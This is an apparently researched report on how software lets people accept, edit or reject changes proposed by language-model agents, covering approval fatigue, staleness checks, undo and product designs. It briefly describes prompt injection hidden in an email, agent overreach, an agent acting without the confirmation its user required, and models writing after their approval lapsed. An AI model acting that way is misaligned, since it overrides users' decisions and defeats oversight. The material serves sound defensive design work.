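# Human confirmation of changes proposed by language models: design, review screens and evidence on approval fatigue

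## Proposing a change and making it

Human confirmation is a step in which a person accepts, edits or rejects a change proposed by a language model before the software makes it. A language model produces text in reply to text and, on its own, changes nothing outside the conversation. Developers let it make changes by connecting it to tools, which are functions that create a calendar event, file a message under a tag, run a command or send a payment. The model writes a request to use a tool (a tool call), and a surrounding program carries it out. When the model makes several calls in a row, reading each result before writing the next, developers call the whole system an agent.

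This set-up does not require a person. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes the ordinary case, in which the surrounding program executes whatever the model proposes. That includes any "write call", the paper's term for a call that changes something, such as a booking or a setting. According to *Tool Approvals*, Vercel's guide to its library for building agents, the library also executes calls immediately unless the developer switches approval on. Confirmation belongs in the gap between request and execution, which *PROVISO* (2026) calls the commitment point.

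In this report, a proposal is a change suggested by a model that a person can see and that has no effect until the person accepts it. A direct action is a change that the software makes from the model's output without confirmation. In the confirmation step, the person accepts, edits or rejects a proposal.

### One email, three proposals

Suppose a client writes on Monday, "dinner moved to Thursday at 7, bring the contract". An application that reads the user's mail proposes three changes based on this line: tagging the message with the client's name, moving Wednesday's dinner in the calendar to Thursday at 7 p.m., and adding a task, "Bring the contract", due on Thursday.

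Each of these involves some guesswork. The word "dinner" makes 7 p.m. more likely than 7 a.m., and "Thursday" probably means this week. "Moved" implies that the dinner is already on the calendar, so the application has to find the right event, or create one if the user never entered it. Google Calendar requires a start and an end for every new event, according to Google's *Create events*. The client gave no end, so if the application has to create the event, the model or the program will invent one. The user may also have two contracts open with this client, in which case the model has to guess which one the client means.

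A proposal can also go wrong for reasons other than misreading. The application might offer to cancel another appointment on Thursday evening to make room. This would be overreach, an action by an AI agent that goes beyond what the user's task required. Or the email might contain a line in white text with an instruction to forward the contract to an outside address. This would be prompt injection, the use of instructions hidden in content a model reads to redirect what it does.

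### The life of a proposal

The model first produces structured output, with named fields for the kind of change, the identifier of the event, the new start and the new end. A program can check these fields in a way that it cannot check prose. It verifies that the event exists in this calendar, that the end falls after the start, and that there is a tag of the given name. These checks test only form, so they would not catch a dinner mistakenly scheduled for 7 a.m.

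The program then stores the proposal as pending. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers on its hosting platform, illustrates the sequence with an expense claim. The code rejects a claim of zero or less. It reports any other claim as awaiting approval, waits up to seven days, and processes the claim only after someone approves it.

In a mail application the model has finished its work by this stage, and the three proposals can sit in a database table. An agent in the middle of a task is harder to pause, because its later steps depend on the answer. The library in LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* saves the state of the run and resumes it after the decision. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a similar mechanism that lets the developer store the state, shut the process down and resume much later. Where a model has written a whole script, Cloudflare's system records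 the exact method and arguments of the call that needs approval and stops the script. After approval it reruns the script from the top, filling in the calls that had already finished from a log so that they do not happen twice.

When a person reviews the proposal, what the screen shows limits what they can judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines cases in which each step looks acceptable but the sequence does something the user had prohibited. An agent could copy clauses of the contract into a file called "dinner notes" and later propose attaching that file to the calendar event, which the client can see. The second request names an ordinary file and a guest the user invited, but the evidence against it is in the earlier step. The paper argues that showing the full history would supply that evidence but leave the reviewer to work out which parts matter.

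The user can accept, edit, reject or ignore a proposed change. An edit produces new values, so the program has to validate the change again. LangChain checks most edited answers against the tool's expected fields before saving them, and advises keeping edits small because a large one may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and run the tool a second time. Rejecting a proposal in a mail application closes it. In an agent, the model receives the rejection and may propose the same action again, so Vercel suggests explicitly instructing it not to retry. Ignoring a proposal changes nothing, but someone has to decide how long it stays open, since a proposal to move Thursday's dinner is useless by Friday. In Cloudflare's example, if the wait expires, the program escalates the proposal to a manager or rejects it.

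One decision can also cover several proposals (bulk acceptance). An everyday example would be a button marked "accept all three" under the client's email. In OpenAI's library, a single approval can cover a short run of computer actions, such as moving the pointer and clicking.

After the user accepts a proposal, the program makes the change and logs it. The sample log in Cloudflare's guide includes the decision, who made it, when, and an optional reason. If the log also kept the proposal as the user saw it, along with any edit, someone could check later whether the user had accepted a mistake.

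### What has to hold in the program

A confirmation step protects the calendar only if the model has no other way to write to it. The program should hold the permission to edit the calendar and use it only for accepted proposals. This is easy in a mail application whose model can only return fields. It is harder with an agent that can run arbitrary commands, because the agent may be able to make the same change in several ways. Anthropic cautions in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code that a rule written for one form of a command does not apply when the same program is called in another form.

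The program must also execute exactly the change that the person saw. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects seventeen security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In twelve of them, the product executed something the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed between approval and execution. One defence is to tie the approval to the content. With a secret key configured, Vercel's library signs each approval request over the tool's name, the call's identifier and its arguments, so any later alteration invalidates the signature. In the default mode of LangChain's library, the answers to several pending calls must be listed in the same order as the requests, so an interface that shuffled the list could attach a "yes" for the tag to the calendar event. The library's newer mode, which the company recommends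 for new agents, gives each call its own identifier.

A proposal can also become outdated before the system applies it. *Approved Too Late* (2026) distinguishes whether an action is acceptable when someone checks it from whether the approval still holds when the system applies it. For example, the user might phone the client on Tuesday, agree on 8 p.m. and correct the calendar by hand, then on Wednesday accept the old proposal for 7. A sound program would refuse to apply that proposal. Google Calendar supports this with an etag, a version marker that changes whenever the event changes. According to Google's *Get specific versions of resources*, an application can send the etag it read earlier with its update, and the calendar rejects the update if the event has changed since then.

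The designer has to decide what the application does after that refusal. The sample code in Google's guide fetches the newest version of the event, applies its own change on top and tries again. If a person approved the change against the older version, this would defeat the check, and it is better to show the proposal again beside the current event. The drawback is that the marker changes with any edit, so a new line in the event's description would expire the dinner proposal even if the time stayed the same. An application could compare only the start and end, which would interrupt people less, but the designer would have to know in advance which fields matter.

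The marker also fails to detect some staleness. If the client writes again on Tuesday to say "sorry, Friday after all", the calendar event has not changed, so the update for Thursday still goes through. The application therefore has to check the email thread as well as the event. Santos-Grueiro makes the general point with an example in which the owner withdraws an approval but the record stays the same. A check of the record's version passes, and the change goes ahead without authority. He also found that LangChain's library and the OpenHands toolkit for coding agents did not reread outside state before running an approved call, so the application has to do it.

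Models cannot be relied on to notice that an approval no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro ran five models through 36 trials each, in which an approval, or a fact it rested on, changed partway through the task. The prompt stated the rule. Without notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol ended 25 of the 36 trials with a write it no longer had authority to make, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ended 30 that way. The models had no way to detect some of the changes, but in the 14 trials where checking again would have revealed the change, the two still made unauthorized writes in 8 and 9 respectively. With timely notice, their totals across all 36 trials fell to 1 and 0. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, still made 15 such writes, most of them before a notice could arrive.

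Finally, accepting a proposal twice should not make the change twice. A user who loses their connection after tapping "accept" may tap again. For the moved dinner this is harmless, because setting the start to 7 p.m. twice gives the same result as setting it once, but creating an event or a task twice leaves a duplicate. Google lets an application choose a new event's identifier, so that a second attempt carries the same identifier as the first. However, according to Google's *Calendar API . events*, the company cannot guarantee that it will detect the collision when the event is created. The application therefore needs to keep its own record of each proposal, change it from pending to accepted in one indivisible step, and refuse a second acceptance. Santos-Grueiro's design goes further by having each approval yield a permission that expires and works only once, with the write itself using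 it up. LangChain also warns that when an interface sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the others may run while their requests still appear open, and answering again runs those tools a second time.

### Four arrangements that look alike

People say "it checks with me" about setups that behave quite differently. The differences are clearest if the user never looks at the screen.

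| Arrangement | When the calendar changes | If the user never looks | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | After acceptance | Dinner stays on Wednesday | The program withholds the write |
| Direct action with undo | At once | Dinner moves to Thursday; a button can move it back | The program keeps the old version |
| Direct action with notice | At once | Dinner moves to Thursday; the user repairs mistakes by hand | The program sends a message |
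| "Ask me first", typed in a chat | Whenever the model calls the tool | Depends on whether the model asked | Nothing |

Undo covers only what the program can reverse. If the application has Google Calendar email the dinner guests, reversing the event does not unsend the email. A notice is weaker than undo because it only reports the change and leaves the user to repair it.

The chat instruction is the easiest to mistake for a proposal, because both can put the same words on the screen. The model writes "Shall I move the dinner to Thursday at 7?", the user types "yes", and the model calls the tool. But the user has agreed only to the sentence, and the call may contain different values. The model can also skip the question, and one agent did act without confirming after its user had told it to confirm first. Anthropic says that in Claude Code the program enforces permission rules, while instructions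 in a prompt affect only what the model tries to do.

Standing rules and automated review also reduce how often a person has to answer. A standing rule is a permission set in advance that allows, forbids or requires a question for a whole class of actions. The user of the mail application might allow all tags, require a question for any event with guests, and forbid deletions. Rules can overlap, so their order matters. Claude Code applies "deny" before "ask" and "ask" before "allow", so a narrow permission cannot override a broad prohibition. In automated review, a model decides in the person's place whether an action may run. Anthropic offers this as a mode in Claude Code, using a second model to examine actions beforehand. A person who sets a standing rule decides about a class of actions without seeing each change, but under automated review the person may not have decided about the class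 or the change.

### Why a person may accept a wrong proposal

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many approval requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes it as users clicking "approve" by reflex after too many prompts. Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking.

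Approval fatigue and habituation overlap, and writers often treat them as the same thing. Fatigue comes from the effort of deciding, so forty difficult proposals in one afternoon could wear a reviewer down even if no two were alike. Habituation comes from seeing the same signal repeatedly. One identical confirmation box each morning tires nobody, but after some months of harmless boxes the user may press the button without reading the text. Both need repetition, whereas automation bias can appear on the first proposal. A new user may accept "Thursday, 7:00 a.m." because the software got the client's name and the day right, and so seems to have interpreted the email correctly.

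Fewer requests should reduce fatigue and habituation, but they give a person no new reason to doubt the first recommendation on the screen. Some failures have other causes. A user who checks the proposal carefully but does not know that the client has since changed the day will also accept a wrong one.

### Catch rate and approval rate

The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful proposals that reviewers reject or correct. The approval rate is the share of all proposals that reviewers accept. Software routinely records the approval rate, but that rate alone is not enough to infer the catch rate.

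If 5 of 100 proposals are wrong, a careful reviewer rejects those 5 and accepts the other 95. A careless reviewer who rejects 5 good proposals at random and accepts the rest, including the 5 wrong ones, has the same 95% approval rate but a catch rate of zero instead of 100%.

In general, let w be the share of proposals that are wrong, c the catch rate, and f the share of good proposals that the reviewer refuses or alters. If an edit does not count as an acceptance, the approval rate is

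(1 − w)(1 − f) + w(1 − c).

A high approval rate may mean that people have stopped reading, or that the model is usually right. When the share of proposals that are wrong (w) is 5%, catching every mistake instead of none lowers the approval rate by only five percentage points, and a small change in the share of correct proposals refused (f) can hide that difference. Measuring the share of wrong proposals caught (c) requires knowing which proposals were wrong, either by planting errors or by judging the proposals afterwards. The catch rate has to be read alongside f, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every mistake but gets no use out of the software.

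## When asking first is worth the user's time

A confirmation step takes a few seconds on every proposal. It helps only when the proposal is wrong and the user notices. Whether it is worth the time depends on how often the software is wrong, how serious its mistakes are and how well people check. Most of this reasoning predates language models and goes back to a program that did nearly the same job as the mail application in the dinner example.

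### LookOut and its two thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook that drafted calendar appointments from email. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something because of it, using a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If the probability was high enough, LookOut looked for a date and time in the text, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could correct and save.

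To decide what counted as high enough, Horvitz used expected utility: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. Let p be the probability that the user wants the help. If the program acts, the expected utility is

p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)

and if it does nothing, it is

p · u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(nothing, unwanted).

Let p be the probability that the user wants the program to act. The expected values of acting and of doing nothing are equal when p reaches a threshold, p\* = h / (h + g). Here h is the harm of acting when the user does not want it, and g is the gain from acting when the user does, both compared with doing nothing. If the harm is nine times the gain, the program should be at least 90% sure before it acts.

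Asking the user adds another line to the graph. An unneeded question usually bothers people less than an unwanted action, while a question before a wanted action is usually a little worse than getting the action without being asked. Asking therefore tends to be the best choice when the probability that the user wants the action is in the middle of the range. The utilities in this table are invented, on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1.

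| | User wants the help | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With these values, the program should do nothing below p = 0.25, ask between 0.25 and about 0.86, and act above that. If questions became more annoying, lowering both values in the "Ask" row by 0.23, asking would not be the best choice at any p.

The thresholds also depend on the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted window does more harm then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the program does nothing. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz also measured how long several users read a message before they opened the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, so he had LookOut wait longer before making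 an offer on those. When LookOut could not find a definite day and time, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends that programs generally do less when they are uncertain, but do it correctly.

Even when LookOut was most confident, it left saving the appointment to the user. The most it did was make a proposal, in the sense used here, and a wrong guess only opened an unneeded window. A present-day agent that writes directly to the calendar can leave a wrong dinner appointment there. Horvitz's p is also the chance that the user wants to schedule something, which differs from the chance that the appointment is correct. It would be high for the client's email about dinner even if the resulting appointment was wrongly set for 7 a.m.

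Recent work on language models uses the same calculation with more inputs. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's comparison to four modes: staying silent, asking, assisting with a draft that the user can reject, and acting. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the model estimate how much the answer to a question would improve its final choice, on average, and ask only if that improvement exceeds the question's burden on the user. Their main criticism of the usual method, asking whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level, is that it ignores the stakes. In one of their tests, a correct guess at an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, but the usual method applies the same confidence threshold to both. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and question burden.

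These were mostly questions about what the user wanted, such as a preferred airline, which users already know. Approving a finished change well is harder because the user has to find any mistakes in it, so the calculation also needs to include how often users find them.

### A rule for small writes

The following rule is this report's own simplification and does not appear in Horvitz or the later papers. For a change that the software has already worked out, it compares the seconds of the user's time taken by asking first with those taken by making the change at once.

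- p is the chance that the proposal is right, including its details.
- L is the cost of a wrong change that takes effect.
- c is the cost of asking.
- d is the catch rate. (The formula for the approval rate in the previous section used c for this.)
- f is the share of right proposals that the user wrongly rejects.
- B is the benefit lost each time that happens.

Acting at once costs (1 − p)L on average. Asking costs c every time, plus (1 − p)(1 − d)L for the wrong proposals that the user accepts anyway, plus pfB for the right ones that the user turns down. Subtracting one from the other, asking beats acting when

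(1 − p)dL > c + pfB.

The left side is the loss the question prevents. Suppose for now that users never reject a correct proposal, so f is zero and the prevented loss only has to exceed c. The numbers below are illustrative, except the catch rate of 0.136, which comes from an experiment, described in a later section, on people approving agents' actions.

| Proposal | p | L | d | c | Loss prevented | Better choice |
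|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0.95 | 10 s | 0.8 | 2 s | 0.4 s | Apply it and offer undo |
| Calendar event | 0.95 | 3,600 s | 0.8 | 5 s | 144 s | Ask |
| Event, weak checking | 0.95 | 3,600 s | 0.136 | 5 s | 24 s | Ask |
| Event, weak checking and a better model | 0.999 | 3,600 s | 0.136 | 5 s | 0.5 s | Act |

A wrong tag takes ten seconds to fix, and a two-second question about every tag takes more time than it saves. A dinner entered on the wrong day might waste an hour, so a five-second question about each event is worth asking even though 19 events in 20 are right.

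Weak checking removes most of that advantage, but asking is still worthwhile at p = 0.95, where a reviewer who catches about one error in seven saves 24 seconds for every five spent. With the better model, asking takes more time than it saves even if the reviewer checks carefully. At p = 0.999 and d = 0.8, the five-second question prevents a loss of only 2.9 seconds. Weak checking also means that asking stops being worthwhile at a higher error rate. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors is worth asking until the model makes fewer than about one mistake in 576 events, but at a catch rate of 13.6% that threshold is about one in 98.

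The rule also gives the confidence above which the application should stop asking about a particular kind of change, which is 0.75 for the tag. If the application can also do nothing, Horvitz's lower threshold applies again. Suppose a right tag saves the user five seconds of tagging by hand. The application should then do nothing below a confidence of about 0.57, ask in the narrow range between 0.57 and 0.75, and apply the tag above that. These thresholds work only if the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

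Wrong rejections are rare, but they can lose the user a lot of time. If the user turns down a correct change to the dinner and then goes on the wrong day, B is as large as L. With f at 2% and B at 3,600 seconds, these rejections lose the user an average of 68 seconds per proposal. Asking a careful reviewer is still worthwhile, because it saves 144 seconds and loses 73. With a weak reviewer, the user would be better off if the application moved the dinner without asking. If the user would notice the rejection and type the event in by hand, B falls to perhaps half a minute and the average loss becomes negligible.

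The rule treats each question on its own, so it leaves out the effect of one question on later ones. If approval fatigue sets in, a question about a tag makes later questions about events less useful. A fall in the catch rate from 0.8 to 0.7 takes up another 18 seconds of the user's time per event, nine times as long as the tag question itself. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) accounts for the demand on attention partly with an interruption budget, a limit on how many questions an agent may ask. It also treats a demanding or poorly justified question as a greater burden than a simple one, so c varies between requests.

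L is also difficult to use because it averages mistakes of very different sizes. An event with the wrong end time may do no harm, while one with the wrong day may lose the user a client. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a controller that predicts the risk of a critical error separately from the chance of success and the burden of interaction, then combines the three in a score for each possible action. A designer who has only one number for L should at least split the changes into groups, such as private events and events with guests, before averaging.

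Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, but does not cover tag suggestions in a mailbox. The requirements for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026).

### Undo in place of a question

Interface designers were arguing against confirmation boxes long before agents existed. In *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, published in A List Apart, Aza Raskin argues that confirming becomes a habit, until people close a document and click "OK" in a single movement. He says a louder warning only makes them want to get rid of it faster. Some programs try to prevent the habit by making users type the name of the thing they are about to delete, but Raskin thinks people then concentrate on the typing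 rather than the decision. He recommends carrying out the action and letting the user undo it. He praises Gmail for offering an undo link after a deletion and criticises Google Calendar for asking "are you sure" and, at the time, offering no way to undo.

David Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, goes further and calls confirmation completely ineffective. His evidence is anecdotal, as he says he has never seen anyone click "No" with relief. Microsoft's design guidelines are milder and recommend undo as an alternative to routine confirmations. Their example is the Recycle Bin, which lets users restore deleted files, so Windows usually does not need to ask before deleting them.

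Only part of this argument applies to proposals from a model. Users can form a habit of clicking through those too, but Raskin and Platt discuss actions that the user has just started. Someone who clicks "delete" knows what they asked for and learns nothing new from the confirmation box. When software proposes to move Wednesday's dinner, the user may first learn of the change from the confirmation screen.

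Undo is also less useful for changes made in the background. A person who deletes the wrong message often realises it within a second or two, but someone whose calendar was changed for them has to look at the calendar or read a notice before they know there is anything to undo.

Undo lowers L in the rule. If n is the chance that the user notices the error while it is still reversible, and r is the time it takes to reverse it, the expected loss from a wrong change becomes nr + (1 − n)L. In the dinner example, with p at 0.95, a careful reviewer and ten seconds to reverse the change, noticing half of the errors in time reduces this loss from 3,600 to 1,805 seconds. Asking first still prevents an average loss of 72 seconds. Acting with undo becomes the better choice only if the user notices at least about 97% of errors in time, or about 80% with the weak reviewer. Undo suits the tag example because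 a wrong tag does little harm even if nobody ever notices it.

Noticing a mistake does not help if its effect has already left the user's account. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly: the system must have saved that state in full, the user must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A private calendar entry can meet all three, but an event with guests fails once the calendar has emailed them. Most of the actions that Smashing Magazine's *How To Manage Dangerous Actions In User Interfaces* (2024) lists as dangerous also fail, including sending an email, placing an order and making a bank transfer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises designers to tell the user plainly when undo is impossible and offer the closest remedy, such as a follow-up email.

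Even a private change can be awkward to reverse if someone has edited the same item since. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a text file, let a second writer change it, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. A method that merged the versions kept the later work if the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file alone if both had changed the same line. Readers had raised the same problem in comments on Raskin's article, one of them after deleting other people's text in a shared editor. In the calendar, pressing "undo" on Wednesday should restore the old time without removing the restaurant address the user added on Tuesday.

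Waghmare and Sufi turn their conditions into a policy with five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing changed | Act |
| R1 | The exact earlier state can come back | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action brings an acceptable result at a known cost | Ask, or act within a budget agreed beforehand |
| R3 | A person or an outside process has to help | Ask each time |
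| R4 | No recovery, as when outsiders have received the content | Never act without authorization |

The classes can be hard to apply. The project had labelled 536 tools, and Sufi reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Of the 148 tools he rated, 75 matched their existing label and 67 were rated harder to reverse than labelled. Some of the disagreement was over whether to count a possible notification to outsiders. A developer who marks a change as "undoable" often makes the same judgement without noticing, and this review suggests that mistakes tend to make changes look easier to reverse than they are.

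### When someone else chooses the error

The rule relies on an average error rate, which makes sense if mistakes fall more or less at random across the user's mail. They may not when the model bases a change on text that someone else wrote. An attacker who hides an instruction in an email chooses a message that the model will misread and also chooses what the misreading leads to. An error is then both likely and very harmful, and the designer's tests on ordinary mail did not include such a case.

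A model that handles 999 of 1,000 ordinary messages correctly could still fail on one hostile message every time, and the attacker could send that message to many mailboxes or reword it until it worked. Once an application forwards files without asking, attackers also have a reason to write emails that trigger forwarding. The 0.5 seconds in the last row of the table of worked examples is therefore a poor guide to whether an application should act on a stranger's email, even if p = 0.999 is accurate.

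Almost everything that a mail application proposes derives from other people's text, including all three proposals about the dinner. If the application asked about all of it, users would again have to answer questions about tags. It is more practical to decide based on the worst change that a permission allows. Tagging a hostile email with the client's name does little damage, provided that no other rule forwards or deletes messages by tag. If the application may invite guests or attach files, the worst case is that a stranger receives a private document, and asking is worth the five seconds it takes almost regardless of p.

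*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, gives another reason to be careful with irreversible actions. An agent may take one based on a stored record that later turns out to have been poisoned. The vast majority of the surveyed systems then have no way to identify which decisions need repair or to return to a sound state.

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether an approval policy works better when it takes into account what an agent has already read. They used recorded runs from two benchmarks, one of which plants hostile instructions in the agent's material. The simpler policy required approval before writes. Once the agent had read something, the stricter policy also required approval before any call that could send data out of the system, unless the destination was on an approved list. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action.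 The simpler policy would have required approval for 18 of those actions, and the stricter one for all 29. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter policy would have required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 for the simpler one.

All 11 additional catches depend on treating the retrieval of a web page as a possible leak. Retrieval can leak private data because the address the agent requests can contain it. The runs came from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody answered the questions, so the result shows where a person could have refused, but not whether they would have.

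Reviewers may catch fewer planted errors than accidental ones, because attackers benefit from making the proposal look ordinary. A list of permitted recipients, or a tool that cannot send attachments, does not depend on anyone reading carefully. Documented injections appear later, among the incident reports.

### Where to put the checks in a long task

An agent that books a trip or fills a shopping cart takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. Approving each step is tedious, but checking only at the end may mean redoing most of the task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat this as a scheduling problem and calculate after which steps the user should check.

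They began by watching eight people use three existing agents on five tasks, 40 trials in all. Seven of the eight disliked checking the agent's work only at the end. Most of them compared the final result with what they had wanted (confirm) and, if it was wrong, read through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake (diagnose). Then they told the agent what to do instead (correct) and waited while it repeated the task from that point (redo).

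The model gives each step its own probability of success and assumes that after one wrong step everything that follows is wrong too. Suppose that the user has verified the task up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish from there is the sum of three parts:

- the time to confirm the result after step j;
- the probability that all the steps from i + 1 to j are right, multiplied by the expected time to finish from j;
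- for each step m where the first error could be, the probability that it is there, multiplied by the time to diagnose steps i + 1 to m, correct step m, redo steps m to j, and finish the task from the last correct step.

The researchers find the best schedule with dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem and reuses the answers. The task always ends with a check, so the program starts with the last step, finds the best plan for the last two steps, and continues back to the beginning.

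The paper's example has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and every confirmation, diagnosis and repetition of a step takes one unit of time. If nothing goes wrong, the user checks after steps 2 and 5. The first two steps have only a 49% chance of both succeeding, so checking before going on is worth the time. If the user finds that step 1 was right and step 2 wrong, the agent starts again at step 2 and the next check comes after step 3. (The paper lists the next checks as 2 from start 1, 3 from start 2 and 5 from start 3, which matches its equation if "start" means the step about to run.) Solving the equation gives an expected 7.5 units for this plan, 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end.

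In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, more reliable agents needed fewer checks. The best schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less, but only a final check when each step succeeded 99% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent at shopping, image editing and the cooking game *Overcooked*. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the calculated intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. With the intermediate checks, the average time fell from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. Time fell by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late.

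Intermediate checks would probably save less time in ordinary use. Every trial in the timed comparison contained an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of such tasks would have no errors, and checking those partway only adds time. The agent's own work also took up about 78% of the measured time. A user who does other things while the agent runs gains less from a shorter run, and each intermediate check interrupts them. The comparison supports checking partway rather than only at the end for an agent that fails about two tasks in three.

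The only loss in the model is time, and a mistake can always be fixed by repeating some steps. This suits a shopping cart before payment, but not an agent whose fourth step sends an email. The researchers suggest that future versions require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

The model also assumes that a check always reveals an error if there is one. In 5 of the 40 trials in the researchers' first study, participants failed to identify an error that was there. Two of these were hotel bookings in which it was unclear what counted as wrong, since the agent had sometimes picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. In the other three, all in *Overcooked*, participants saw that the result was off but could not find the step that had caused it. The model treats every step before a passed check as correct, so if a check misses an error and the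 task later fails, the user starts the diagnosis after the last passed check and never looks at the step that went wrong.

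## What current products ask people to confirm

Everyday products differ in which changes they leave for a person to accept. Linear and GitHub Issues, which teams use to track bugs and tasks (called "issues"), now use a model to help triage new issues, or sort them as they arrive. Gmail offers to turn emails into calendar events, so it is the closest of the three to the dinner example.

### Labels, assignees and events

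The version that Linear (2025) previewed in August 2025 only proposed changes. A panel on each new issue showed a suggested assignee, project and label, along with possible duplicates. The user could accept or dismiss a suggestion, or hover over it to see the reason. In Linear's example, the program suggested assigning the issue to a colleague called Nan because he had handled earlier problems with the mobile app launch, and it listed two alternatives.

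A month later, according to Linear's *New to Product Intelligence* (2025), the company let teams accept suggestions automatically, either for a whole property or only for certain values. A team might always accept the suggested team and assignee, for example, but accept a label only if it is "bug". The screen marks properties set this way, and users can hover over them to read the reasoning or change the value. Linear also keeps the model's suggestions visibly separate from values set by people or rules. Without that distinction, a label from the model looks like one a colleague chose, and the next reader has less reason to question it.

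GitHub (2026) released a public preview of a similar feature in July 2026, but it sorts changes by confidence. The agent rates each change high, medium or low. High-confidence changes take effect at once, and the rest wait in a panel on the issue. The panel shows each proposed change (a label, type, field or assignee, or closing the issue) with its reason and rating, and users can accept or decline the suggestions one by one or all together. The threshold for applying changes immediately depends on a setting for the repository, the project's store of code and issues. Users can also tell an automation to suggest a change instead of applying it, and GitHub says the change then waits even if its rating is high.

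This resembles Horvitz's upper threshold, with three ratings in place of a probability. GitHub says people then spend time only on the changes most likely to need a second look, but that depends on accurate ratings, because a wrong change rated "high" is applied without waiting for review. The rating also doesn't reflect how much harm a mistake would do. Wrongly closing a customer's bug report usually does more harm than mislabelling it, even if the model is equally sure of both. Linear lets a team set rules for each property according to the stakes, but as the company describes them, these rules do not depend on how sure the model is. A team on GitHub could account for both confidence and potential harm by telling its automation to suggest closing issues rather than close them.

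A person can correct a wrong label by hand in either program. Reopening an issue is also easy, although people who follow it may already have received an email saying it was closed.

In March 2025, Google added an "Add to calendar" button to Gmail on the web, which appears when Gemini, the company's language model, detects an event in an email (Google, 2025). The user starts the process by clicking it. The button does not appear if Google has already extracted the event by other means, as it does for flights and restaurant bookings. When Google brought the button to phones in August, it said that Gemini would offer to add all the events if an email contained several (Google, 2025).

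Accounts differ on what happens after the user clicks Gmail's "Add to Calendar" button. Tom's Guide's *Gmail just got a huge AI upgrade* describes a sidebar where the user confirms the details and edits them before adding the event. In 9to5Google's *Gmail adding Gemini-powered ‘Add to Calendar’ that auto-detects event details* (2025), the click opens the sidebar and Google enters the title, date and start time automatically. If the event is already in the calendar at that point, the user has approved it before seeing those details and has to correct any error afterwards. Google limits the harm from a mistake by leaving out guests, so nobody else receives an invitation for the wrong time and the user can delete the event. A button that only adds events would still not suit the client's email, because the old dinner would remain on Wednesday.

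### Agents in browsers, chats and on the desktop

OpenAI's system card for Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser, describes three levels of control. The agent asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it works in a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise actively. It declines some high-risk operations. Watch mode demands more of the user than confirmation, because they have to notice a bad action and stop it in time, whereas with confirmation the agent does not act until the user approves.

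Developers who build agents with Amazon's Bedrock Agents can choose user confirmation, which asks a person to approve or refuse a proposed action, or return of control, which lets the person change the action's parameters or add information before it runs. If an agent proposed a dinner for 7 a.m., for example, return of control would let the user correct the time instead of refusing the whole change.

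Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services. Its 2025 specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts. The protocol cannot enforce this, so each application's developers decide whether to ask for confirmation.

In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner (*How Agents Ask for Permission*, 2026) tested five commercial agents: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, and two desktop agents, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex. They connected the chatbots to a Gmail account created for the test and gave the desktop agents access to a folder. Then they repeated the same tasks, such as drafting and sending an email, under each permission setting.

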